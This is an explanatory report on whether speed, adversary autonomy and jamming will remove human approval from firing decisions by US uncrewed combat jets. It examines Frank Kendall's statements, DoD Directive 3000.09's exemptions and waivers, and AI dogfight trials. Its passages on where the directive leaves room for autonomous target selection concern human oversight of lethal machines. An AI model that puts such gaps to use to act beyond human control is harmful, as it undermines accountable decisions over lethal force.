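# The argument that adversary autonomy and jamming will force humans out of uncrewed air combat decisions

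## What is the argument, and who makes it?

A collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) is an armed jet with no pilot aboard that flies with crewed fighters. A person gives it general orders, and its software works out the manoeuvres. The United States Air Force ordered its first production CCAs in June 2026, which has made an older dispute about who should decide when such an aircraft fires more pressing. Frank Kendall, Secretary of the Air Force from 2021 to 2025, holds that a force that requires a person to approve each shot will lose to one that does not. Others add that an enemy will jam the radio link needed to send that approval. If both claims are right, governments may have little choice but to let the aircraft fire without it.

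### The aircraft and the decision to fire

An engagement is the sequence of finding an object, identifying it, selecting it as a target and firing on it. The dispute is about where in that sequence a person has to act. Suppose a CCA guards a block of sky ahead of an F-22, and two hostile fighters enter it. Under per-shot approval, often called "human in the loop", the CCA's software reports the first fighter to the F-22 pilot and waits. The pilot approves or refuses a missile against that fighter, then does the same for the second. Under supervision, or "human on the loop", the software selects both targets and fires while the pilot watches and can stop it. Under prior authorization, the pilot or a commander approves shots beforehand, for instance against any fighter of a certain type that enters the block within the next half hour, and the software fires within those limits.

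These arrangements need a radio link at different times. Per-shot approval needs a working two-way link at the moment of firing. Supervision needs one for as long as the pilot is supposed to be able to stop the machine. Prior authorization needs one only until the person has finished giving the order, which may be before take-off. A commander can also approve a class of targets in advance and then supervise while the link lasts.

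The Air Force showed in October 2026 how a pilot might command one of these aircraft. An F-22 pilot in flight gave orders to a single YFQ-44A, a prototype that Anduril builds and calls Fury. Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, compares the pilot to a quarterback. The pilot issued high-level directives, and the YFQ-44A's software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks in real time. ExecutiveGov (2026) also reported that the pilot did not fly the YFQ-44A directly.

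An earlier trial better shows what the orders are like. In February 2026 an F-22 pilot directed an MQ-20 Avenger, an older jet drone that its manufacturer, General Atomics, uses as a stand-in for a CCA. According to SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots* (2026), the pilot had it fly combat air patrols, change waypoints and respond to simulated threats. In a first version of the test in October 2025, the pilot had used a tablet in the cockpit, and a General Atomics vice president admitted that working a tablet while flying a fighter and operating its weapons is very hard. Pilots' limited attention is therefore a reason for broad orders regardless of what the enemy does, and it will be a stronger reason when a pilot has several CCAs to manage.

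None of these flights establishes who would approve a shot. The Air Force has not disclosed which manoeuvres or combat tasks the YFQ-44A performed, or what software it used, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*. New Atlas' *Skunk Works makes history* described the first F-22 trial as "on-the-loop" control, with the pilot as a supervisor who could step in. But that described how the pilot directed the drone, and a pilot could leave all the flying to software and still decide whether to fire.

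The Air Force's habit of calling its CCAs "semi-autonomous" adds confusion because the word has two meanings. Applied to the aircraft, it mostly describes how they fly. In Pentagon weapons policy, a semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon system, once someone has activated it, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. A "semi-autonomous" jet could in principle carry out either kind of engagement.

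The programme is now well past the experimental stage. On 17 June 2026 the Air Force awarded production contracts to General Atomics for the FQ-42A and to Anduril for the FQ-44A. ("F" stands for fighter, "Q" for uncrewed, and the "Y" on earlier versions marked a prototype, according to General Atomics' *U.S. Air Force Awards GA-ASI Production Contract for FQ-42A CCA* (2026).) The first order was for 150 aircraft, according to Shephard Media's *June drone digest* (2026). The Air Force then planned to have more than 150 ready for combat by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually, according to AVweb's *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts*. By October it was speaking of 500 by 2032. Unless production runs well ahead of the June plan, about 350 of those would have to be delivered in roughly the last two years.

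The Air Force also chose six companies to compete over the software that will run the missions. Troy Meink, the current Air Force secretary, called that software "the cornerstone of the CCA concept" in a statement quoted in The Tribune's *USAF awards production contracts for semi-autonomous collaborative combat aircraft*. So the Air Force is buying the aircraft while the software that would make any decisions is still under development.

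### The steps of the argument

Different people put the case differently, but it comes down to three premises and a conclusion.

1. Software can find, judge and fire on a target faster than a person can, and in air combat that difference decides who wins.
2. Adversaries, China above all, will let their machines fire without waiting for a person.
3. In a serious war the enemy will jam the link between the pilot and the CCA (that is, transmit radio energy so that a receiver cannot make out its signal), and a machine that must wait for approval will then be unable to fire.
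4. Therefore people must leave the decision to fire.

The first two premises work together. If both sides made their machines wait for a person, neither would be at a disadvantage from the delay. But speed gives each side a reason to delegate first, and expecting the other side to do so turns that advantage into something closer to a necessity. The third premise, jamming, is independent of the other two. Even in a slow fight against a scrupulous enemy, per-shot approval fails if the approval cannot arrive. But jamming matters only where and while it works, whereas the speed premise would apply even over a perfect link. A reader can therefore accept one line of argument and reject the other.

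The argument also depends on a premise, usually unstated, that no government will accept defeat to keep a rule requiring human approval. That premise is plausible for a war of survival but less obvious for a limited war.

The larger difficulty is that "the decision" in the fourth line is ambiguous. It could mean approving each missile launch, or the whole process of deciding what the aircraft may attack, where, and on what evidence. The line can be read as any of three conclusions of very different strength. The narrow one is that militaries will give up approving each shot, the middle one is that people will only supervise, and the broad one is that human judgment will no longer play any part in the decision to use force.

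The premises do not support the three conclusions equally. Speed supports the narrow conclusion because waiting for a person takes time. It supports the middle one only if a supervisor can still react quickly enough. Jamming also supports the narrow conclusion, but it undercuts the middle one because a pilot who has lost contact with a CCA cannot supervise it. Prior authorization remains possible despite both speed and jamming, and a person who approves in advance has still made a judgment. The broad conclusion therefore needs a further premise, either that this advance judgment is worthless or that machines will come to set the limits as well as act within them.

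### What Kendall has said

Kendall faced this question long before he ran the Air Force. In 1975 he was an Army officer in Europe with a battery of Hawk anti-aircraft missiles, and a switch on his console would have let the system shoot down aircraft on its own. "We never, ever put that switch on automatic," he recalled in *A Conversation with Secretary of the Air Force Frank Kendall* (2025), the transcript of an event at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He later ran the Pentagon's weapons buying as under secretary of defense, from 2011 to 2017 according to *Lethal Autonomy*, a University of Pittsburgh notice of one of his talks.

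During that term he told the ComDef conference in Washington that commercial investment would spread automation to everyone. He said the United States would keep human control of lethal weapons to protect innocents, and he supported that, but he added, "I'm not sure that others will." The report, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Battlefield Transformations*, bears no year, but it mentions the Third Offset strategy, a Pentagon effort from late 2014 onwards to regain a technological lead, so the remarks probably date from the last two years or so of his term. They already contain the second premise, but he accepted the disadvantage he described and drew no conclusion from it about American rules.

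By November 2023 Kendall had changed his position. Lipton (2023), in *As A.I.-Controlled Killer Drones Become Reality, Nations Debate Limits* in The New York Times, reported Air Force generals as saying that humans would approve lethal action beforehand, at least at first. In a separate interview, Kendall said that the machines would eventually need the power to take lethal action on their own, with humans overseeing how the military deploys them.

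311 Institute's *The Pentagon gets closer to fully autonomous war with new edict* quotes him as saying, "Individual decisions versus not doing individual decisions is the difference between winning and losing". He added, "you're not going to lose", which supplies the premise about defeat that the argument otherwise leaves unstated. He thought opponents would not accept the same limit, and that "it would give them a huge advantage if we put that limitation on ourselves". These remarks support the narrow conclusion, since he wanted to drop the human decision on each individual shot but keep people in charge of deployment.

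His best-known statement came a few days later, on 2 December 2023, at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California. "If the human is in the loop, you will lose," he said, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*. In the next sentence, which is quoted less often, he allowed for human supervision of the AI but warned that "if you try to intervene you are going to lose". A supervisor is usually defined as someone who can stop the machine, but Kendall warned against doing so. His position is therefore the middle conclusion in name, but it removes most of the supervisor's power.

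He did not draw the broad conclusion. In the same session he said that nations enforce the laws of war against people, not machines, and that the task was to settle whom to hold responsible and what to require of institutions before they field such weapons. On this account, human judgment moves earlier, into design, testing and the rules for use. General David Allvin, then the Air Force chief of staff, also talked about speed at a separate session of the forum, but he wanted algorithms to free analysts to "do what only humans can do", by which he meant making the decision. Brown and co-authors, in a paper for the Air Force's Air University, describe a struggle within the service between leaders who doubt the wisdom of fully autonomous tactical aircraft and a prominent group that wants to move quickly towards them.

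On 2 May 2024 Kendall flew in the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that AI can fly it, in mock combat against a crewed F-16 over California. *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard* (Copp, 2024) reported that he had seen enough to trust the still-learning software to decide whether to launch weapons. He also said that there would always be human oversight when weapons are used. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he called the contest "roughly an even fight" six days later and said that the AI was not yet ready to deploy. The aircraft fought within visual range, with simulated short-range missiles and guns, so the flight is weak evidence for combat beyond visual range, where pilots cannot see each other and fight with radar and missiles.

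In the same remarks, he was more specific about the adversary's possible advantage, suggesting that an opponent could "turn the dial" on its software so that it requires less certainty that an object is a threat before firing. Even if two machines react equally fast, the one with the lower threshold will tend to shoot first, but it will also make more mistakes.

Two months later, in July 2024, he sounded more cautious than he had at the Reagan Forum. "Our policy is to have meaningful human control of the application of force," he told Breaking Defense (*When AI makes a fatal mistake, who's to blame?*, 2024), and he said that the Air Force would keep that policy. But he added that it leaves a lot of "gray space" about how certain one must be of a threat, and how confident of sparing civilians, before using a weapon. People can set both thresholds in advance and write them into software. Breaking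 Defense also noted that Pentagon policy never required a human in the loop. "Meaningful human control" is therefore compatible with ending per-shot approval if control means setting the thresholds. He did not say whether that kind of control would be meaningful.

At the CSIS event in January 2025, a week or so before he left office, he described a future force in which machines make decisions at machine speed and "humans will have to oversee". He reasoned that even the best pilots cannot take in everything in a saturated fight, so they simplify the problem and fall back on a few basic things. Yet he also thought crewed aircraft would still need reliable communications with uncrewed ones, and he expected crewed fighters to manage formations of CCAs for the foreseeable future. The argument's most prominent advocate was therefore planning on a working link. His case rests on speed and on adversaries,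 and jamming plays almost no part in it.

Knox Press published Kendall's book, *Lethal Autonomy: The Future of Warfare Whether We Like It or Not*, on 7 July 2026, according to Porchlight Books' *Lethal Autonomy* (2026). It covers land, sea, air, space and cyberspace in turn and sets out how to design forces around autonomous weapons. According to the publisher's description in Simon & Schuster's *Lethal Autonomy*, the book describes a change that will leave current militaries almost entirely obsolete. Kendall was more sober that March in ChinaTalk's *Iran and the DIB with SecAF Frank Kendall*. He said that automated weapons will become the norm and that the United States must win a race with China to make the transition, but he could not say that it was winning. He thought culture and will would matter as much as technology.

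In the same conversation, Kendall made the remark that fits his record least well. He was discussing a contract dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, which wanted terms against, among other things, "completely autonomous lethality with no human in the loop". Kendall opposed putting such terms into contracts, but he said that preventing autonomous killing of this kind was good and that laws and policies already prohibited it. Taken literally, this contradicts what he said at the Reagan Forum. The most likely explanation is that he was using "in the loop" loosely, to mean any human involvement at all. If so, he was rejecting the broad conclusion but not the narrow one.

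On 16 July 2026, at a roundtable that the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies held on the book, he came closest to the broad version of the argument. Once AI is "doing a better job of deciding who to kill than the person", he said, "let the AI do it", though "you got to be confident of that". Military Times reported that he wanted testing, firm rules for the software and intensive simulation to show when human interventions help. In 2023 the person had to step aside for being too slow, but now the person should step aside for having worse judgment, through fear, fatigue or ordinary error. That reason would apply even without an enemy or time pressure, and his examples were a rifleman facing pop-up targets on a range and a police officer at a traffic stop. It also requires much better evidence. Timing tests can show that software is faster, but showing that it chooses targets better requires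 knowing what the right choice was in a wide range of confused wartime situations.

### The case from jamming

The main text for the third premise is *The autonomous battlefield and why the U.S. military isn't ready for it*, an essay by David Petraeus and Isaac C. Flanagan that Foreign Affairs published in March 2026. Petraeus is a retired American general who commanded in Iraq and Afghanistan. Petraeus and Flanagan (2026) open with a claim very like Kendall's, that "the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose". They argue that this is because machines act at speeds no person can match and because electronic warfare cuts the links between operators and machines.

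The full essay, reproduced in QOSHE's *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026), relies mostly on the second cause, jamming. Petraeus and Flanagan count a system as autonomous once it no longer requires a person at the controls, which can happen when jamming cuts the link and onboard programming takes over. They write that both sides in Ukraine now field drones that do this by default. They expect a further step, which they call autonomy from launch, in which a formation of machines would adapt to events and choose among actions its commander has authorized. People would monitor the formation and could redirect it or call it off as long as communications stayed open.

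Nearly all the human work then happens before the mission. The commander has to specify the area, the time limit, the permitted targets, the forbidden actions, the conditions for breaking off, and what the machines should do in unforeseen situations. In one of the essay's examples, an order lets machines strike enemy armoured vehicles moving within a set corridor but requires a person to confirm any target within 500 metres of a hospital or school. This combines prior authorization with per-shot approval. If jamming cuts the link near the hospital, the machine presumably has to hold its fire. Petraeus and Flanagan don't say so, but in their example the military accepts some loss of effectiveness in return for human judgment.

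Their words firmly support the narrow conclusion, support the middle one only while communications last, and do not support the broad one. They think people must keep deciding when to escalate, how to deal with populations and whether a strike serves political aims, especially in democracies.

Their evidence is also weaker than their opening suggests. They acknowledge that autonomy from launch exists "only in fledgling form", in thousands of drones among millions that people still steer. Their main example is an assault near Kharkiv in December 2024 that a Ukrainian brigade carried out entirely with uncrewed systems. People controlled those systems throughout, and the brigade lost none to jamming, which they attribute to careful planning and disciplined communications. Their cases are all small drones, ground robots and boats. A CCA working with an F-22 has different radios and flies at different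 distances from the jammer, so the premise needs separate support for air combat.

### Who holds the broad conclusion

Kendall, Petraeus and Flanagan all stop short of predicting full AI control, but others do not. *Humanity's Last Order*, an August 2026 Small Wars Journal essay about war after 2030, predicts that AI will entirely control military operations, at least in the decisive early engagements. It adds that any nation which insists on keeping people in the loop, "or, for that matter, on the loop, will lose". This would end human supervision as well as per-shot approval and, if "entirely" is meant literally, limits set in advance too. Yet the essay's third opening proposition is that officers and strategists must understand war as deeply as humanly possible, which suggests that they would still have something to decide.

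People who regard the trend as a danger also challenge the middle conclusion. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that supervision breaks down under realistic conditions because people tend to trust the machine's output and have less time to decide, which reduces their role to "rubber-stamping". Kendall similarly warns that a supervisor who intervenes will lose, though he offers this as advice, while the group is raising an alarm. The group also argues that an enemy can corrupt the data, deceive the sensors or manipulate the behaviour of an autonomous force, making reliance on autonomy a weakness. If that is right, the first premise is incomplete. The faster side wins only if its software is also hard to fool, and a person who is too slow to approve each shot might still notice that the software has started choosing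 the wrong targets.

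## Does United States policy require a person to approve each shot?

United States policy does not require a person to approve each shot. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which governs these weapons, contains no such rule and never uses the phrase "human in the loop". Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012, according to a primer by the Congressional Research Service (2026). The department reissued it in January 2023, citing changes in the world and in the department, and its own requirement to renew directives periodically. When Kendall told the Reagan Forum that a force with a human in the loop would lose, the current text was ten months old and already allowed much of what he wanted, subject to conditions.

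### What counts as "appropriate" judgment

The Department of Defense's current policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not require a person to approve each shot. It requires developers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A pilot who directs a CCA is an operator, but the officer who approved the mission the night before is a commander, whose judgment also counts. Before a weapon that selects its own targets enters development, officials must check that its design leaves room for judgment "in the envisioned planning and employment processes".

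The Pentagon has never said how much human judgment is appropriate. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis, cites a 2016 statement in which the US mission to the United Nations said the term "appropriate" was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the setting. The analysis concludes that the standard does not require operators to be in constant control.

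On its own, this standard would exclude very little, but narrower requirements add specific limits. A weapon must complete its engagements within a period and an area that match what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator. Testers must try it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The people who authorize or operate it must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that tell forces in a particular campaign when they may fire.

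Rules of engagement could still require per-shot approval. A commander fighting near busy airline routes could order that no CCA fire without a pilot's consent. The order would bind everyone under that command, but only for that campaign, and the next commander could drop it.

The directive also allows some of the trade-off that Kendall was asking for. Developers must minimize the probability and consequences of failures. Under the directive's definition of "failure", this means reducing the risk of unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, not pushing risk as low as possible "by never engaging targets".

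### The line between choosing a target and describing one

The distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons has the most practical effect, and it depends on what counts as an operator's selection. The operator may select an individual target or a "specific target group", such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft. A particular model of aircraft does not qualify as a group.

This divides shots that a person approves in advance into two kinds. If the F-22 pilot tells a CCA to attack the four fighters now on radar to the north, the CCA may fire four missiles without further approval and still count as semi-autonomous. If the pilot tells it to attack any fighter of a certain type that enters a block of sky within the next half hour, it is acting as an autonomous weapon system, because the pilot has described a kind of target and left the software to find the individual aircraft.

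In a semi-autonomous weapon, software may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected targets and decide when to fire, as long as the operator decides which targets to engage. Just Security roughly equates this category with "human in the loop", but the operator need not approve each launch.

The policy allows autonomous weapons, but senior officials must approve most of them twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve again, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. These officials check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target, that lawyers have reviewed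 the weapon, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it does not work as intended.

In cases of urgent military need, any of the four can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a provision drafted by lawmakers and listed in AGORA, would require the secretary to give notice of such waivers. The waiver clause does not extend to the requirement for appropriate human judgment, which is in a separate paragraph.

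### Three cases in the air

A CCA that fires at a target its pilot chose is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review, provided that its developers don't intend it to act as an autonomous weapon in any mode. The same category covers "fire and forget" missiles, which home in on a target without further help after launch. For those missiles, the directive relies on tactics and procedures that make it likely that the seeker, when it switches on, will find only the selected targets.

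The difficulty starts when the targets move. Four fighters flying together can split up, and others can join them, before the CCA arrives. Just Security raises the same problem with a tank formation that scatters, and notes that the Pentagon has not said how tightly bounded a specific target group has to be. Formations routinely break apart in air combat, so pilots and lawyers would face that question early.

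Two of the exemptions from senior review look relevant when a CCA defends itself. One covers supervised autonomous weapons that defend installations with personnel, or platforms with personnel aboard, against "time-critical or saturation attacks" (sudden or massed ones). It doesn't cover a CCA protecting itself, because a CCA has nobody aboard. It might cover a CCA shooting down a missile on its way to the F-22, since the text allows "networked" defence, in which the weapon need not be on the platform it protects.

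The other exemption covers supervised autonomous weapons that defend "operationally deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles". The Pentagon added it in 2023, since the 2012 version had exempted only the defence of crewed installations and platforms. It applies directly to a CCA and, unlike the first exemption, doesn't require the attack to be sudden or massed or the defence to be "local". The weapon must still engage only materiel (equipment), and an operator must be able to step in and stop it before it does unacceptable damage.

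So the Pentagon already has a category in which an uncrewed jet could select a target and fire without human approval of the shot or senior approval of its design. The limits of that category are less clear. A missile closing on the CCA is plainly materiel, but the directive leaves open whether the exemption covers a crewed fighter, which is equipment with a person inside it. The directive also does not define "defending". A CCA that shoots first at a fighter turning towards it is in some sense defending itself, so a broad reading would exempt a good deal of ordinary air combat.

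Jamming also complicates the exemption, which applies only to weapons that an operator supervises. The definition of supervision refers to how developers designed the weapon. If the pilot's stop button works over a radio link and the enemy cuts that link, the weapon still has a supervised design, but the pilot can no longer supervise it. On the more cautious reading, a CCA whose designers expect it to keep selecting targets without a link falls outside the exemption and needs the full review, though the text does not say so explicitly.

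A CCA that can choose its own targets needs the full review, even if pilots would normally leave that function off, because the review also covers weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. Kendall's Hawk battery in 1975 had a switch between such modes. An operator-supervised battery that guards a base against air attack would probably be exempt today, but a CCA with the same switch, sent forward to hunt enemy fighters, would not.

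The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons does not cover weapons with a mode in which they are "intended to function" autonomously. A CCA whose software could pick targets can therefore be exempt from review if its developers have provided no such mode. Just Security notes that some existing weapons can run fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous in the field only because of doctrine and policy. Whoever decides that a weapon is exempt must document the decision before formal development and again before fielding, so if the Air Force treats the CCA as semi-autonomous, the Pentagon should have a written explanation.

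Commanders could not switch on such a capability in wartime on their own authority, because they need specific approval to modify or use a weapon outside its exemption. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or missions also triggers a new review. The Air Force is still choosing the CCA's mission software, so the aircraft could need several reviews. With the approval of four officials, a single software update could let a CCA that attacks only what its pilot selects choose its own targets. In an emergency, a waiver from the deputy secretary could replace those four approvals.

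### When the link fails

The 2012 version required developers to design any semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform so that, if communications degraded or failed, as they would on a jammed CCA, the weapon would not select and attack targets that an authorized operator had not already selected. The 2023 version omits this clause and mentions jamming only in a list of possible causes of failure, alongside spoofing, decoys and coding errors.

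The change permits less than someone who accepts the case from jamming might think. Under the current definitions, a CCA that begins to select new targets once its link drops has an autonomous mode and so needs senior review. A CCA without that mode may still finish attacking the targets its pilot selected before the link failed, which the old clause also allowed. If it can't do so within the limits its commander intended, it has to break off, because it can no longer get input from an operator.

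The change mostly made the rule less clear. An engineer could build to the old clause and a tester could check it, but the present rule has to be worked out from two definitions and an exemption. When the directive first appeared, the Federation of American Scientists quoted its definition of an autonomous weapon as one that needs no further intervention "by a human operator". The 2023 definition drops the word "human", but this is harmless because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

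### The update ordered in 2026

This policy may change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a presidential order on AI in national security, gave the secretary of war 90 days to issue an updated directive and required him to review it every year. ("Department of War" has been a secondary name for the Defense Department since September 2025.) A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth with concerns about a hasty revision. The letter dates the order to 5 June, which put the deadline at 3 September, in line with the early-September date in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

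The order gives little guidance on what the new text should contain. It calls for "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command and criticizes bureaucracy that slowed adoption under earlier administrations. The phrase "human judgment" does not appear, and "human oversight" appears only once, in a criticism of competitors for using military AI with little regard for it. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, that the order places accountability for military AI in the chain of command and not with outside regulators.

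The order could even support a stricter rule, because it requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and take corrective action as needed. No pilot can monitor or correct a CCA that has lost its link. A Pentagon lawyer could therefore argue that such an aircraft should not select new targets, though another could argue that it should, because the order also demands the removal of barriers to rapid deployment.

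The deadline passed without a public text. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays reporting by The Washington Post, indicated in late September that the Pentagon had not released the revision. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) described a 30 November memo that set dates for the new command Hegseth wants for uncrewed forces. The milestones she reported did not include a revised directive, but this is only a faint hint, since a memo about setting up a headquarters might not have mentioned one anyway. The presidential order also called for a classified annex, so some of the guidance may never become public. For now, the January 2023 text is the only published basis for describing the rules.

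According to IANS, the United States and Russia forced negotiators to remove several safeguards from a proposed UN framework on lethal autonomous weapons, including a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI. That requirement is much closer to the rule Kendall attacked than anything in Directive 3000.09 is. His argument works better as a reason to refuse such a commitment than as a criticism of the rules his own department had in 2023.

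The Senate Armed Services Committee defined human judgment in its version of the fiscal 2027 defence bill. A definition in law would constrain the Pentagon more than the directive does, because the department can rewrite its own directive but not a statute. But the definition has no force until both chambers pass it and the president signs it. Another provision of the same bill, section 917, would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own budget line and career fields. In October the National Law Review described that section as "Senate-only", with its place in the final act uncertain.

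### Hegseth and targeting doctrine

Hegseth's public remarks have mostly been about adopting AI quickly. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that he has repeatedly dismissed earlier caution about AI tools and encouraged rapid work on autonomy. The Pentagon promised an "AI-first" force in a January 2026 memo. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for the Autonomous Warfare Command, which is due to begin operating on 1 October 2027, according to the memo that Vincent obtained. The command's stated mission is to build and sustain affordable uncrewed forces in quantity, and it does not address who should approve a shot.

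Reports about targeting doctrine are more relevant to that question. In June 2026 Bloomberg reviewed internal documents and reported that the Pentagon had revised its doctrine on choosing targets and would give AI a larger part in the process. The Russian outlet Life.ru covered the report in *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026). The headline means that the Pentagon will entrust AI with choosing targets in future wars, but the outlet's own summary mentions only a more important role. Targeting doctrine covers the whole process by which staffs find, rank and assign targets, much of it hours or days before a strike. Software could do far more of that work while a person still approved every target. A larger role for AI is consistent with Hegseth's enthusiasm, but it is not evidence that the Pentagon has authorized machines to fire on their own.

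### Who releases the weapons

Companies' statements about human control of their weapons can be unclear. Anduril, which makes the FQ-44A, also makes the Altius, a family of smaller drones. According to Just Security, Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an operator "on the loop", which suggests that the person only supervises. But in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said that once the drone has identified a potential target, the operator must make the final decision on whether to engage. The hardware could apparently support either arrangement, and the military customer decides which to use. An Altius is very different from a jet fighter, but the CCA's buyers will face the same choice.

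The Air Force has said publicly that a person will be involved in a CCA's decision to fire, but it has not promised that a person will approve each shot. Under the directive, a CCA operating with the prior authorization that Air Force generals described to The New York Times in 2023 could count as semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on whether the person approves particular target aircraft or a class of them.

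The policy question about the YFQ-42A's first missile firing, in 2026, is who chose the target and whether the aircraft could have chosen a different one. A pilot's consent to the launch would not show that the Air Force means to require consent in war, since safety rules would call for a person in charge of a live missile on a test range anyway. The Air Force also would not have removed the person just by letting software pick the moment of release, because the directive lists "timing of when to fire" among the tasks that a semi-autonomous weapon may perform.

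None of this is evidence that the Air Force has taken people out of the decision to fire. There is better evidence that the checks on such weapons are weak. On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of ten officials, each working on a different Pentagon project that uses AI for tasks such as identifying targets or processing surveillance. According to KJZZ, four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after it entered service. The sample is small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and KJZZ does not say whether any of them was a CCA.

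The directive requires officials to verify, before fielding an autonomous weapon, that a regime is in place to detect changes in its data, use or surroundings that could make it fail. The Pentagon office that helps teach staff about the responsible-AI guidelines had authority to hire ten people in 2023, but by February 2026 it had filled only three posts. The auditors thought the department was unlikely to fill the rest.

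## How much does waiting for a human decision cost in air combat?

The effect of waiting for a human decision depends mainly on how far apart the aircraft are and how many shots one person has to approve. Kendall's best-known figures compare only how fast a pilot and an AI act. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) reported that he told the Reagan Forum the best pilot alive takes "a few tenths of a second" to do something that AI does in a microsecond. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) had just briefed him on tests of crewed against uncrewed fighters, in which he said the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test".

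Those tenths of a second are the reaction time of a pilot flying a single aircraft. Approving a CCA's shot could easily take several seconds, because the pilot has to notice the request, look at what the software has found, judge it and answer. But a CCA will often fire from so far away that its missile needs most of a minute to arrive, and at that range several seconds may matter less than a few tenths do in a close fight.

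### Close combat

In a dogfight, two aircraft within sight of each other manoeuvre for a shot, and the chance to take it may last less than a second. Software has beaten people convincingly at this, at least in simulation. In the final of DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020, a program written by Heron Systems flew a simulated F-16 against a human F-16 pilot and won all five fights, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). The pilot had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had recently finished the Air Force's course for weapons instructors. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* that he lasted longer in each successive fight but never hit his opponent.

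The rules of the simulation help explain why speed counted for so much. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes them in its account of Lockheed Martin's program, which came second. Each aircraft had only a gun, which did damage whenever the opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a two-degree cone in front of the attacker's nose. Damage built up fastest at the short end of that range. The programs could adjust the controls 50 times a second, so they could make 15 adjustments while a pilot took three tenths of a second to react.

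Speed was only one of the software's advantages. The simulation gave it the opponent's exact position, speed and orientation, without the errors of real sensors. Banger flew with a fake control stick in a virtual seat, according to C4ISRNET. He also began by following the Air Force's training rules, which forbid passing within 500 feet of another aircraft, and the program, which had no such rules, exploited his habits. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who ran the trials for DARPA, attached "plenty of caveats and disclaimers" to the result, Fortune (2020) reported. The 5–0 score doesn't show how much of the software's success came from faster reactions and how much came from perfect information.

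The trials did not test the decision to fire. The simulation counted a hit whenever the geometry was right, and Pope and colleagues say their program was "not truly taking shots". The only other aircraft was always the enemy. The result is a reason to let software handle the manoeuvring, but it is not evidence about whether software can tell what it should shoot at.

Pope and colleagues also found that the same program, given the same inputs, produced slightly different outputs on different models of graphics processor, which should worry anyone who has to certify fast software as safe. The differences were around a millionth, but at 50 adjustments a second they sometimes grew large enough to turn a win into a loss. The team fixed this by cutting off the later decimal places.

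DARPA then moved to the X-62A, a modified F-16. In December 2022 software from four developers flew it against simulated opponents with simulated weapons, and the team found some differences between live flight and the earlier simulations, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). In September 2023 the X-62A fought a crewed F-16 for the first time, and the two came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their combined speed, they were just over a second from meeting.

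*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reported that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, and that the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights. Officials would not say who won. After his own flight the following May, Kendall thought a less experienced opponent would have lost, according to Defense One's *AI-powered F-16 impresses ride-along SECAF in dogfight*, but that contest was roughly even, much closer than the 5–0 result.

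The X-62A flights came somewhat closer to the decision to fire. The Pentagon said the team had tested whether the software complied with combat training rules and kept to "clear avenues of fire", which is part of judging whether a shot is safe. But testers had arranged the one-on-one fight, so the software never had to work out whether the other aircraft was hostile. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, said the school had picked dogfighting as a hard problem on which to start testing such software in the air, and that anyone who saw only a machine that could dogfight was missing the point.

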